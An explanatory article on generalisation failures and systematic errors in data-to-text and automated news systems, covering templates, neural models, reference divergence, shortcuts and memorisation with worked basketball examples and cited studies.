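# Generalisation failures and systematic errors in data-to-text and news-generating systems

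## What are data-to-text and news-generating systems, and when is an error systematic?

Data-to-text generation is the production of prose from structured data, such as tables, database records, series of temperature readings or graphs of facts. It is part of natural language generation (NLG), the branch of computing that deals with expressing information in human language. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) lists weather forecasts, sports news, financial reports and health care among its uses. News-generating systems use the same techniques to write copy for publication. Some start from data, while others take an existing article as input and rewrite or summarise it.

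Commercial text generation is older than the chatbots that made it famous. CoGenTex, the only company in the field for most of the 1990s, became known for software that wrote weather forecasts in English and French for the Canadian weather service, as Dale recounts in *Navigating the text generation revolution* (2023). A single news agency now puts out thousands of automated stories a quarter, most of them without an editor reading them first. Repeated mistakes deserve particular attention in these conditions, because a program that misdescribes one kind of match, company or storm will tend to misdescribe the next one in the same way.

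### A match record and the ways to get it wrong

Here is the record of an invented basketball game.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 March 2026 |
| Team 1 | Harwick Herons, 98 points |
| Team 2 | Dunmore Foxes, 91 points |
| Player | Lena Ortiz (Herons), 27 points |
| Player | Mara Quinn (Foxes), 22 points |

A correct sentence for this record would be "The Harwick Herons beat the Dunmore Foxes 98–91 on 14 March 2026, with Lena Ortiz scoring 27 points for the Herons and Mara Quinn 22 for the Foxes." Even this sentence requires a small inference, because the record has no field for the winner and the program has to compare 98 with 91 before it can choose the word "beat".

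Each faulty version below changes one part of that sentence.

| Error | Faulty wording | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | "beat the Dunmore Foxes 98–81" | The Foxes scored 91 |
| Wrong name | "with Mara Quinn scoring 27 points for the Herons" | Ortiz scored the 27 |
| Wrong word | "lost to the Dunmore Foxes 98–91" | The Herons won |
| Unsupported statement | "beat the Dunmore Foxes 98–91 for their third win in a row" | Nothing about earlier games |
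| Omission | The sentence stops after Ortiz's 27 points | Quinn scored 22 |

Researchers have developed finer taxonomies for annotating game reports, but these simple types are enough to describe many errors. Press Gazette's *AI reporters churn out error-strewn stories for football websites* describes an AI-written report on the 2026 Women's FA Cup final that gave the score as 2–0 when it was 4–0, named the wrong scorers, said that absent players had played, and attributed an apparently invented quote to a manager.

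Faithfulness is the degree to which a text conveys its input without adding, changing or omitting anything. It differs from truth. The claim that the Herons had won three in a row would be unfaithful even if it were true, because nothing in the input supports it. If the Foxes scored 91 but the scorekeeper typed 89, a report giving 89 would be faithful but false. "Hallucination" is the common name for an unsupported statement, though writers often use it for wrong numbers and names too.

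Omissions need more careful judgement than other types of error, because whether a missing fact counts as an error depends on the task. If the input is five lines of data, a client may reasonably want every fact in the text. A full basketball box score has hundreds of numbers, so a report has to be selective, and it can normally leave out a substitute's two rebounds but not the final score.

### Template systems

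A template system fills slots in prewritten sentences by following handwritten rules. The sentence for the match might come from a line such as "The [winner] beat the [loser] [score] on [date]". One rule would find the winner, and another would replace "beat" with "thrashed" when the margin passes 25 points. Dale describes the commercial platforms as a mixture of canned text, variables and conditional statements, with some grammatical help for things like plurals. Larger systems work in stages. They select the content, put it in order, group it into sentences, choose words, decide how to refer to each person or team, and produce the finished text.

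The best-known newsroom example is the Associated Press (AP), which in 2014 began to automate its stories on company earnings with Wordsmith, a program from Automated Insights. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how the AP editor Philana Patterson prepared it. She had to decide which storylines the figures could support, such as whether the company made a profit or a loss and whether it beat or missed the analysts' forecast. A business reporter knows roughly when a result is far from expectations, but the program needed exact ranges for a "large" and a "small" gap. Those ranges determined the wording and whether a miss went into the headline. Editors checked every story in the first quarter. After that, most went out on the wire without human review.

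With automation, AP's earnings coverage rose from about 300 stories a quarter in 2014 to 4,700 in the first quarter of 2018, according to Automated Insights figures reported in IR Impact's *How automated financial news is changing quarterly earnings coverage* (2018). Forbes began using a similar product for earnings previews in 2012, and a year later the investigative newsroom ProPublica used it to describe more than 52,000 schools, according to the Tow Center's *The State of Automated Journalism in Newsrooms*. Weather, election results, earthquakes and local sport also suit automation because these stories follow a formula and the data arrive in a fixed layout.

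According to Osuji and colleagues, template systems are faithful to the data by design, because the program copies each value into its slot. But the resulting prose is stiff, and the templates take a lot of manual work, since those written for basketball are of little use for house prices.

### Neural models trained on pairs

Researchers next tried to do without the handwork. After some years of statistical methods they turned to neural networks, which learn the whole step from data to prose out of examples. Each example is a pair: an input x, such as a match record, and a reference text y that a person wrote for it. The network assigns a probability p(y | x) to a text given the data, and training adjusts its internal parameters so as to lower

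−log p(y | x)

across all the pairs. The quantity is small when the network gives high probability to the very words of the reference text. No term in it measures whether those words agree with the data. The network becomes faithful only as far as faithful wording is the best way to predict what the human writers wrote.

WebNLG is one of the standard collections of such pairs. Its inputs are triples, which are single facts written as subject, relation and object. One triple records that Abilene Regional Airport serves the city of Abilene, Texas. In the 90 studies that Osuji and colleagues examined, WebNLG and the E2E dataset each appeared 24 times, and RotoWire, which pairs basketball statistics with game reports, appeared 14 times. Newsrooms probably used these networks less than researchers did, since most of the suppliers Dale profiled in 2023 still sold products built on templates and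 hand-written rules.

### Large language models

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and encyclopaedias, and then trains on examples of instructions with good responses. After this training, a user can have it write from data, such as a match record, by prompting, which means giving it the data and a written instruction. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* gives a typical instruction for triples.

 

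The prompt in that 2026 paper requires the model to use only the given facts, leave none out, infer nothing and keep every number and date unchanged.

Instead of relying on prompting alone, developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on pairs of data and text. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) compares the two approaches on weather forecasts, ice hockey results, phone specifications and other data, aiming for fluent text that faithfully reflects the input. It also tests a cheaper method, training a small model on texts written by a larger one. Length is one practical difficulty, since weather records in the collection average about 3,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room in a prompt for worked examples.

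Journalists use these models for news gathering, production, verification, distribution and moderation, not just for writing stories from tables (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025, in *Natural Language Generation*). Opinion is divided on whether the models should write unsupervised. Dale (2023) reports that United Robots, a Swedish supplier of local sport, property and weather stories, had ruled them out for individual texts because its stories had to be factual and nobody checked them before they reached readers. By 2026, according to a second-hand report in Mediafax's *Inteligența Artificială produce materiale personalizate despre Cupa Mondială de fotbal*, an executive of WSC Sports was claiming that the company's AI produced live-updated World Cup articles and match summaries for an Israeli broadcaster with no human intervention.

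Van Miltenburg and Lin still considered rules and templates the most reliable choice for text that is published automatically. But they noted that every type of system can depart from the truth by misreading a signal or selecting facts in a misleading way.

### Training distribution, overfitting and shortcuts

Suppose a developer trains a network on the records of 5,000 past basketball games and the reports that journalists wrote about them. The training distribution is the range of inputs and texts in that collection, together with how often each kind occurs. If only 10 of the games went to overtime, overtime is very rare in the training distribution. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was absent or rare in training. Examples here would be an overtime game, a hockey match, a record with a new field for attendance, or a game played years after the last one in the training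 data.

It is much harder to tell which inputs are out-of-distribution for a large language model. Few people outside the company that built it know what its training text contained, so researchers often have to make an informed guess.

Overfitting means fitting the details of the training examples so closely that performance on new inputs suffers. Suppose one training report contained the words "Ortiz led the Herons with 27 points", and the network now produces them whenever Ortiz and the Herons occur together. The sentence is correct for the training record but wrong the next week, when Ortiz scores 14 in an ordinary game. Developers catch this by holding back some records from the same source and testing on those.

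A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right output in the training data without being the reason for it, and testing on held-back records from the same source doesn't expose it. For example, if a league's data feed always listed the winning team first, a network could learn to write that the first team beat the second without comparing the scores. It would also be right on the held-back records, because they came from the same feed. If the league then started listing the home team first, the network would report every away win as a home win.

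Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate the same thing with pictures. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures with that arrangement and fell to random guessing once the shapes moved, since it had learned location instead of shape. Their scheme for telling such rules apart carries over to text, if "right" means faithful to the input:

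| What the network has learned | Training records | New records of the same kind | Out-of-distribution records |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overfitted rule | Right | Often wrong | Unreliable |
| A shortcut | Right | Right | Wrong where the cue misleads |
| The intended rule | Right | Right | Right |

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally distinguishes misleading cues that come from the world from those that come from how the data was collected. Home teams might really win more often than visitors, which would make "home" a plausible but unreliable substitute for "winner". The order of teams in the feed, by contrast, is an accident of collection. A network can learn to use either cue, because training rewards it for producing the right words, however it arrives at them. Learning to check which team comes first may also be easier than learning to compare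 two numbers.

None of this applies directly to a template system, which learns nothing from examples and so cannot overfit or pick up a shortcut. It has no training distribution, only a range of inputs that its designers foresaw, and its weak point is any case outside that range. Patterson told Nieman Reports that she had to think of as many variables as possible, and "even then you might not think of every variable".

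### Systematic and random errors

A systematic error recurs whenever a certain kind of input occurs. For example, a program might write "won in normal time" after every overtime game, and rerunning it would not fix the mistake. Random errors vary from run to run. Language models commonly pick each next word partly by chance, so the same record can yield a correct sentence nine times and an incorrect one the tenth.

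Real systems fall between these extremes. A model might get overtime games wrong in eight runs out of ten and other games wrong in only one. The useful comparison is between the error rate on one kind of input and the rate on all other inputs, over repeated runs.

The overtime fault is more worrying than a random one, even though it can easily produce fewer errors. In a season of 1,000 games, ten of which go to overtime, the program with the overtime fault publishes ten false reports. A program that makes random errors in one report out of ten publishes about 100 false reports, and does more damage that season if nobody checks them.

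A publisher of thousands of texts can usually do some checking, and simple checks catch random slips far better than systematic errors. An editor who reads 20 reports chosen at random has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one random slip, but only an 18 per cent chance of seeing an overtime game. Generating each report three times and comparing the versions will expose most random slips, because the versions will disagree. The overtime fault produces the same error in all three, and an editor can easily mistake that agreement for reliability.

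The number of affected stories also grows with output. At AP's 2018 volume, a condition that affected one company in a hundred would put the same false statement in about 47 stories a quarter. Unusual cases are also often the ones readers care about, such as a final that goes to overtime or a company whose results break the pattern.

One repair can remove a whole family of systematic errors. Most of the first drafts that ProPublica received for its school descriptions had mistakes, usually data in the wrong part of the story, and developers changed the code after editors marked up the drafts. A neural model has no equivalent line of code to correct, so a developer may have to change the training data, the prompt or the checks around the model.

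The right repair depends on the cause of the error, which is rarely clear from a published sentence. If a report says a team "won in normal time" after an overtime game, the cause could be a shortcut in a neural model, a rule that a template designer forgot to write, or a data feed that never marked the game as overtime. A reader who sees the error repeated can only infer that overfitting or a shortcut caused it. Testing that inference requires access to the inputs, and preferably to the system itself.

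## How does training teach a system to write what its data do not say?

A neural text generator learns to imitate the reference texts in its training pairs. If the people who wrote those texts added facts that the paired data lack, or left out facts that the data contain, the network learns to do the same. Researchers call this mismatch source-reference divergence. It differs from a shortcut, which a network can learn even when every reference is accurate.

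### What the training objective rewards

The network produces text one word at a time, so the training loss, the sum of −log p(y | x) over all pairs, can be split into one term per word. Each term is −log of the probability the network gave to that word of the reference. In "Ortiz scored 27 points before a sold-out crowd", the loss penalises the network for giving a low probability to "sold-out" just as it does for "27", although only the 27 is in the record.

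Suppose that 60 of 100 training reports mention a sold-out crowd and that nothing in the records predicts which ones. Let q be the probability that the network gives to the phrase. The phrase then contributes

L(q) = −60 log q − 40 log(1 − q)

to the loss. The first term covers the 60 reports with the phrase and the second covers the 40 without it. L is smallest where 60/q = 40/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. With natural logarithms, the loss at that point is about 67. A network that gave the phrase a probability of 0.01, and so hardly ever invented a crowd, would have a loss of about 277, and further training would push it back towards 0.6.

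With 100,000 reports in the same proportion, the best value would still be 0.6, and the network would do well on held-out records from the same source, so this is not overfitting.

How often the program mentions a sold-out crowd depends on how it picks its words. If it samples according to the probabilities, about 60 per cent of its reports will mention one. If it always takes the most likely wording, all of them will, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and a habit of most of the human writers becomes a systematic error.

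Some of these statements will be true by chance. If 60 per cent of future games also sell out, about 24 per cent of reports will contain a false claim when the program samples its wording, and 40 per cent will when it always picks the most likely wording. If the publisher then uses the program for a league that plays in half-empty halls, every mention of a sold-out crowd will be false.

The same arithmetic applies to omissions. If 60 of the 100 reports leave out the losing team's top scorer, a program that picks the most likely wording will tend to leave her out every time.

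### How far references depart from their data

WikiBio contains more than 580,000 training pairs, each matching the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the opening of the article. Nobody wrote the openings from the boxes, so there was little reason for the two to agree. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Michael Dahlquist, whose reference text calls him a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, although the box does not mention the band.

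For each pair of table and reference text, three raters judged whether the reference contained only information that a reader could infer from the table. By majority vote, 38 per cent of the references passed. The raters agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because they had different ideas of what one can reasonably infer. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but references that go beyond their tables are clearly common.

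In a separate test on 1,100 tables, raters compared texts two at a time and preferred the best neural network's sentences to the human references. They had been told to count unsupported information against a sentence even if it was true. The result therefore shows that the human sentences were poor examples of the task the network was supposed to learn, not that the network wrote better biographies.

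Divergence also distorts scoring. BLEU, a standard automatic score, counts the word sequences that a text shares with its reference. Dhingra and colleagues proposed an alternative, PARENT, which also looks at the table. They illustrated the difference with three possible sentences about Dahlquist, identical up to the word "drummer":

| How the sentence ends | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.76 |
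| "a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false sentence first because "in the" and "band" happen to match the reference. PARENT gives a word sequence full credit if it occurs in the reference, and otherwise partial credit according to how well the table supports it. Its measure of what a text has missed gives little weight to reference content that the table doesn't support, and also includes how much of the table the text covers.

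Across the systems tested on WikiBio, the simplest version of PARENT had an average correlation of 0.84 with human judgements, against 0.48 for BLEU. PARENT was much less reliable on individual pairs of texts, where even its best version agreed with the raters only about 60 per cent of the time.

PARENT would also miss the sold-out crowd in many reports, because it credits any match with the reference, even when the data do not support it. Dhingra and colleagues argue that a system is unlikely to produce the same extra words as the human writer. That is reasonable for the name of an obscure band, but not for a stock phrase that occurs in 60 of 100 references.

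### What happens when developers clean the data

Showing that divergence causes errors requires changing the training pairs and training the system again. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) did this in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*. They used the E2E dataset, in which crowd workers described restaurants from short lists of attributes such as food, price range and area. In up to 40 per cent of the pairs, the description omitted or added information. For example, one worker wrote that a coffee shop was in the city centre when the attributes placed it by the riverside.

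Dušek and colleagues kept the texts and corrected the data. Their script searched each text for known phrasings and rebuilt the list of attributes the text expressed. They then measured the slot error rate, which is the number of added, missing and wrong values divided by the number of values in the input. The table gives results on the original test set for TGen, a neural generator, with and without a "reranker" that picks the candidate text with the fewest estimated errors.

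| Training data | TGen without reranker | TGen with reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% |
| Only added facts corrected | 13.09% | 3.09% |
| Only missing facts corrected | 2.61% | 0.53% |
| Fully cleaned | 0.97% | 0.12% |

Cleaning the data improved accuracy more than adding the reranker did, with little harm to style. In a manual check of 100 texts, the version with the reranker produced 22 omissions and 14 slight disfluencies when trained on the original data, but no factual errors and five disfluencies when trained on cleaned data.

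However, almost all of the original errors were omissions. Without the reranker, added facts accounted for only 0.06 percentage points of the 15.94 per cent error rate. The experiment is strong evidence that incomplete references teach a system to leave things out, but it has little bearing on invented details such as crowds. The cleaned collection also had far more distinct inputs than the original (8,362 against 4,862). Dušek and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the cleaned data's accuracy but allow that its more complex examples may have contributed. A second generator, SC-LSTM, barely improved, from 31.51 to 29.37 per cent, so its main problem probably had another cause.

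Correcting the data is also harder when the records have no field for a detail in the text. The E2E script could change a coffee shop's area to the city centre because the records had a field for area. To cover the sold-out crowd, a developer would have to add an attendance field and then supply figures for every future game.

The alternative is to edit the text. Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) built the *ToTTo* dataset from Wikipedia sentences that seemed to match a table on the same or a linked page. Annotators marked the table cells that supported each sentence, deleted every unsupported phrase, replaced unclear pronouns with names and repaired the grammar. For example, they cut the opening clause about a German under-23 title from a sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker because the table had no such result. Deletion changed 85.3 per cent of the sentences and cut their average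 length from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens.

Models trained on the edited sentences were still often unfaithful. Human raters judged about 76 per cent of the better model's outputs faithful, against 93.6 per cent of the human references. In one case, the reference said Western Province lost a 1939 rugby match 17–6, but the model's output said they won. Parikh and colleagues did not compare these models with one trained on the unedited sentences, so the figures don't measure how much unfaithfulness the cleaning removed. Divergent references can't be the main cause of the remaining errors. Faulty inputs may explain some of them. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) reports that ToTTo's inputs often have problems, and sets out to correct those instead of the references.

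### Radiology reports that refer to missing scans

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray usually has the patient's earlier scans, and writes things like "unchanged from the prior radiograph". A program that receives only the new image has nothing to compare it with. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) found that 76.3 per cent of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports, contained at least one of 18 keywords linked to earlier scans. The share that make real comparisons is somewhat lower, because "change" can also describe a finding, as in "degenerative changes in the spine".

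Systems trained on these reports write the same way. In sample outputs from Ramesh and colleagues, one system calls the outline of the heart "stable", another calls contours "unchanged", and a third writes that an enlargement "may have progressed". The input is an image rather than a table, but the mechanism is the same as in the example of the sold-out crowd. A doctor could mistake an invented comparison for evidence that a patient's condition is steady. A sports report has the same fault if it calls a victory the "third win in a row" when the input has no record of earlier games.

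The team cleaned the reports by rewriting 103 of them by hand and using most of these to train a small language model to mark each word as "keep" or "remove". Running the model on the whole collection reduced the keyword count from 259,376 to 82,074. They also tried using GPT-3 to rewrite the sentences, but it was less accurate and would have cost an estimated $16,560, even with a filter to pick out the relevant sentences.

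Deletion damaged some sentences, leaving fragments in the cleaned reports such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours", which has lost its verb. A phrase like "heart size is stable" poses a deeper problem, because it should be replaced with a description of the heart's present size, which the sentence does not give. Unless a person looks up the size, that information is lost.

Ramesh and colleagues then retrained a report generator on the cleaned collection. Its scores for similarity to expert-edited reports rose only slightly (the best BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, went from 0.2292 to 0.2351), but the samples they inspected contained far fewer references to earlier scans. This generator selects existing reports or sentences, so it cannot output a phrase that has been removed from the collection. Removing a phrase from the training data gives a weaker guarantee for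 a network that composes its own sentences.

### Labelling the noise instead of removing it

A developer could throw away the worst pairs. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, tried this on WikiBio by training on the cleanest 20 per cent. The resulting texts were slightly more precise than those of a model trained on everything, but they covered less of the table, and the BLEU score fell from 41.0 to 31.9. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) describes cleaning as effective for moderately noisy collections such as E2E, but WikiBio is much noisier.

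Filippova's method keeps every training pair and labels each one by how noisy it is. A program scores each pair from 0 to 1, sorts the scores into five bands, and puts a tag for the band in front of the input. After training, the user always supplies the tag for the cleanest band.

In the basketball example, a good noise score would put most of the 60 reports that mention the sold-out crowd in the noisier bands and most of the other 40 in the cleaner ones. The network would then give the phrase a high probability after a "noisy" tag and a low one after a "clean" tag. The training objective still makes the network imitate its references, but the user can now choose the "clean" tag to make it imitate the faithful ones.

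The method depends on the score. Fillippova tested two. The simpler one is the share of the words in the reference that do not occur in the data:

noise = 1 − (words in both) / (words in the reference)

Scoring noise by whether a reference's words appear in its table penalises legitimate paraphrase and inference. One reference calls Ozren Nedoklan a "footballer and manager", which follows from the clubs and years of management in his table, but the pair scores as noisy because the table doesn't contain those words.

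The other score uses two networks, one given the data and one given only the texts. If the data give a man's profession as writer but not his nationality, the network with the data assigns a high probability to "writer" after "is a", while the text-only network leaves some probability for "french". When "french" comes next, the text-only network has given it the higher probability, which suggests that the word did not come from the data. The score is the share of words for which this happens and the network with the data also ranked a different word first. Nedoklan's reference has a score of zero by this method.

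Raters judged the outputs for 200 tables, with three ratings each:

| Model | Fluent | Faithful | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 51% | 4.5 |
| Tag from word overlap | 93% | 76% | 4.3 |
| Tag from two networks | 96% | 66% | 4.5 |

The word-overlap tag produced more faithful sentences and the two-network tag preserved coverage, so the choice depends on whether a missing fact or an invented one does more harm. Neither is close to faithful enough for automatic publication. Both tags also lowered the BLEU score, from 41.0 to about 36. At least part of this drop is expected when the references themselves contain unsupported facts, but a developer who chose models by BLEU would have rejected the improvement.

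*Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) adapts the idea by adding a similar tag to a method that trains the network to prefer good texts over bad ones. The tag was necessary because the "good" texts were the references, which also contained unsupported statements.

### Memorised examples

The sold-out crowd is a pattern found in many reference texts. A network can also memorise a single training pair, the simplest form of overfitting, and then reproduce its text for the wrong input.

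Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this in translation from German to English. They trained ten models on different random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs. For each pair they compared the translation quality of the models that had trained on it with that of the models that had not:

memorisation = average score with the pair in training − average score without it

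A high value means that the models could translate the sentence only if they had seen that exact example. Many of the most memorised pairs were odd, such as repeated "mjam" translated as repeated "gobble".

The team then put one common word in front of each German sentence and translated it again, trying 30 different words. For 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, at least one word produced a translation that had almost nothing in common with the first. This happened for only one of 100 randomly chosen sentences. The gap was smaller when memorisation was measured by exact match to the reference, with counts of eight and four.

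In another experiment, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 deliberately wrong pairs to the training data, about 12 per cent of the enlarged collection. In one version, they attached the same 21 English sentences to thousands of unrelated German ones. They tested the model on 21 German sentences that were not in its training data. Nine of the translations were unrelated to the input, and eight of those were exact copies of a training sentence. From English to German, there were only two such copies. The model's BLEU score on an ordinary test set hardly changed (33.26 against 33.65 without the wrong pairs), so a routine evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

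Much of this probably carries over to neural data-to-text systems. They use similar networks and the same objective, and their datasets also contain rare inputs and stock sentences that recur under many different records. The nearest equivalent of the inserted word would be a new field at the start of a record. Some datasets are also very small, such as RotoWire, which has only about 4,900 training reports and so offers few other examples to correct a wrong pattern. But E2E has about eight reference texts for each input, which should make any one of them harder to memorise.

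The rates for German sentences do not predict how a basketball generator will behave. But a developer can repeat the test by training with and without certain records, adding a harmless field, and checking which reports go badly wrong. Removing every memorised example would be a mistake, though. Raunak and colleagues draw on Feldman's theory that memorising a rare case can help a network with other cases of the same rare kind.

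### Does fine-tuning a large language model have the same effect?

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, still trace unsupported statements to data collection and fine-tuning, among other stages of development. But a large language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning, so a reference text can now go beyond what the model has learned as well as beyond its input.

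Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the effect of unknown facts on PaLM 2-S, a Google model now several generations old. They asked it factual questions many times with different example prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

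The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy fell as it learned them. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as fractions of the training set, and accuracy is a percentage. If half of the training set is unknown examples, learning them all lowers accuracy by about four points, slightly more than learning the known half raises it.

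After brief training on only unknown facts, the model correctly answered 95.6 per cent of the questions on which it had been most reliable beforehand. After 50 passes through the same data, it correctly answered only 55.8 per cent. Long training on facts that it partly knew did almost no harm. Either stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage.

Later research supports the general finding. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises work by Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in their training were answered. It also cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that models become more likely to produce a newly learned name, even in unrelated contexts. A football report that names last week's scorer for no reason would contain this type of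 error.

But most of these experiments use "closed-book" questions, which the model has to answer without a source. In data-to-text generation, an unfamiliar fact is not necessarily a problem. Ortiz's 27 points would not be in any model's memory beforehand, but the number is in the record and the model only has to copy it. The harmful references should be those with facts that are in neither the record nor the model's memory, because the model can reproduce them only by guessing. This is an inference from the closed-book results, which do not test it directly.

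Early stopping would probably help with only some of these references. A model takes a long time to learn a detail that occurs once, like the name of Dahlquist's band, so a developer can stop training before the model learns it. But a phrase that occurs in 60 reports out of 100 is among the first things a model learns, so the developer has to find it and deal with it in the data.

References written by a larger model, like those Song and colleagues used to train a small one, still need this check. Raunak and colleagues replaced the human translations in their collection with a model's own and used an automatic filter to estimate how many were unrelated to their source. The filter flagged 41 pairs in the original collection, 120 in the machine-written version, and 688 when the model writing the translations had trained on the repeated wrong sentences.

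## Which shortcuts do text generators learn?

A network can learn to write false sentences even when every reference text in its training data is true. Suppose a developer trains one on records of 100 basketball games, each paired with an accurate report. Each record marks which team played at home, and the home team won 90 of the games. The network has to learn when to write "the hosts won" and when to write "the visitors won". Here is the training loss for those two phrases under three rules it could learn.

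| Rule | Loss over 100 games |
|---|---|
| Give each phrase a probability of 0.5 | 69 |
| Always give "the hosts won" 0.9, whatever the score | 33 |
| Compare the scores | Close to 0 |

The second rule halves the loss without any arithmetic. Comparing the scores would remove nearly all of the remaining loss, but a large network can also do that by memorising the ten away wins. It then gets all 100 training games right without learning to compare two numbers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives such memorisation as a reason why networks with very many parameters are especially prone to shortcuts.

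The generator will be right about 90 per cent of the time on new games from the same league, but it will misreport nearly every away win. In a league where home teams win only 55 games in 100, it will get about 45 wrong. Cleaning the reference texts would help with the sold-out crowd but not here, because these texts contain no mistakes and every record includes the score.

### What counts as evidence of a shortcut

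The 90 home wins in the data don't prove that the network uses the home field. A false "the hosts won" after an away win doesn't prove it either, because the network might have compared the scores and got the comparison wrong. A developer can get better evidence by marking the other team as the hosts, leaving each team's score unchanged and generating the report again. If the new report names a different winner, the network was relying on the home field.

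Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, used this kind of test on classifiers, which sort texts into categories instead of writing them. They first listed the words that most influenced whether a classifier labelled a review positive or negative. They then checked whether each word mattered across different kinds of review. A word like "great" should matter in all of them, so a word that matters only in film reviews, such as "Spielberg", is suspect. But "delicious" matters only in restaurant reviews and is a valid cue, so they finally replaced each suspect word with near-synonyms. Changing "iPhone" to "ipod" in a review of a television remote changed the label from positive to negative, although the reviewer's opinion of the remote was the same.

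Such a change can alter more than the cue. In another example, replacing "bread" with "loaf" produced the phrase "keep loaf I made fresh", and the bad grammar might have affected the verdict. Another weakness is that the first step uses attention scores, which indicate how much weight the network gives each word. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers have manipulated such scores to mislead people.

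### Column names that predict the wording

The clearest evidence from data-to-text generation comes from the Logic2Text task. The system receives a table and a logical form, a formula for the fact that its output sentence should express. For a table of New Jersey Devils ice hockey games, one formula means "find the game with the highest attendance and give its date". The people who wrote the training examples apparently liked to mention the biggest crowd, so the operation for finding a maximum often appeared with the attendance column.

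In *Investigating the Robustness of Natural Language Generation from Logical Forms*, Liu, Gan and colleagues (2022) rewrote such formulas by hand and left the tables unchanged. In the hockey example, they swapped the two column names, so that the formula meant "find the latest game and give its attendance". A correct sentence would say that the latest game drew 15,081 people. GPT-2, an early language model that the team had fine-tuned for the task, instead wrote that "the game with the highest attendance was the game played in 2005".

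The team made 809 altered examples and checked 100 outputs from each test set by hand. For T5, another language model, the share of sentences consistent with the formula fell from 83 per cent with the original formulas to 41 per cent with the altered ones. For GPT-2, it fell from 71 to 31 per cent.

Unusual formulas may be harder for several reasons, so the drop alone doesn't identify the shortcut. The wording of the errors is better evidence. Another formula specified the attendance at the highest-scoring game in a Scottish football cup, but GPT-2 again wrote about the highest attendance.

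This happens partly because the network doesn't use position. It receives the formula as a string of words, in which the meaning of "attendance" depends on where it appears. A network that uses only which column names are present will do well as long as they appear in their usual places. The sports feed that always lists the winner first can cause the opposite mistake, where the network relies on a position that has no meaning. Reversing the two teams in a record would show whether a particular system makes this mistake.

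### Frequent names and facts that displace rarer ones

In a harder version of the task, the system gets a table without a formula and has to write something that follows from it, such as a count or a comparison. One table listed two United Kingdom release dates and one United States release date for the album *Black Ice*. A model built on GPT-2 wrote that the album had come out twice in the United States.

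Chen, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *De-Confounded Variational Encoder-Decoder for Logical Table-to-Text Generation*, attribute this error to a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the table and the sentence and so creates a misleading correlation between them. They suggest that the network has learned to favour a frequent name that resembles the right one. If z is the hidden factor, ordinary training learns

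p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. The table x affects how likely each value is, so a table of countries can make "the United States" more likely before the network has worked out which country the sentence is about. Chen and colleagues aim for

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z)

instead. The notation do(x) means that someone sets x by hand, which cuts its link with z. Each value of z then has the same weight for every table. To give z a useful meaning, the team trained it to predict frequent names that were in the table but not in the sentence.

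Raters judged that the tables supported 25.8 per cent of the sentences generated with the method, compared with 19.1 per cent for the same GPT-2 system without it. Generating ten candidates and choosing one with a trained selector raised the figure to 30.8 per cent.

The improvement is only indirect evidence of a shortcut. The team assumed the confounder and did not test it by swapping the two countries in the table. In tests on a version without GPT-2, removing the prediction of unmentioned names lowered an automatic score for whether the table supports the sentence by only 0.6 points on one dataset and 0.4 on another. Much of the gain probably came from other parts of the system, such as the part that learns which names the sentence should mention.

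Frequent facts can also displace rare ones when a model answers from memory. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked the language model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. The training text linked men with the phrase "AI scientist" 431 times and women not at all.

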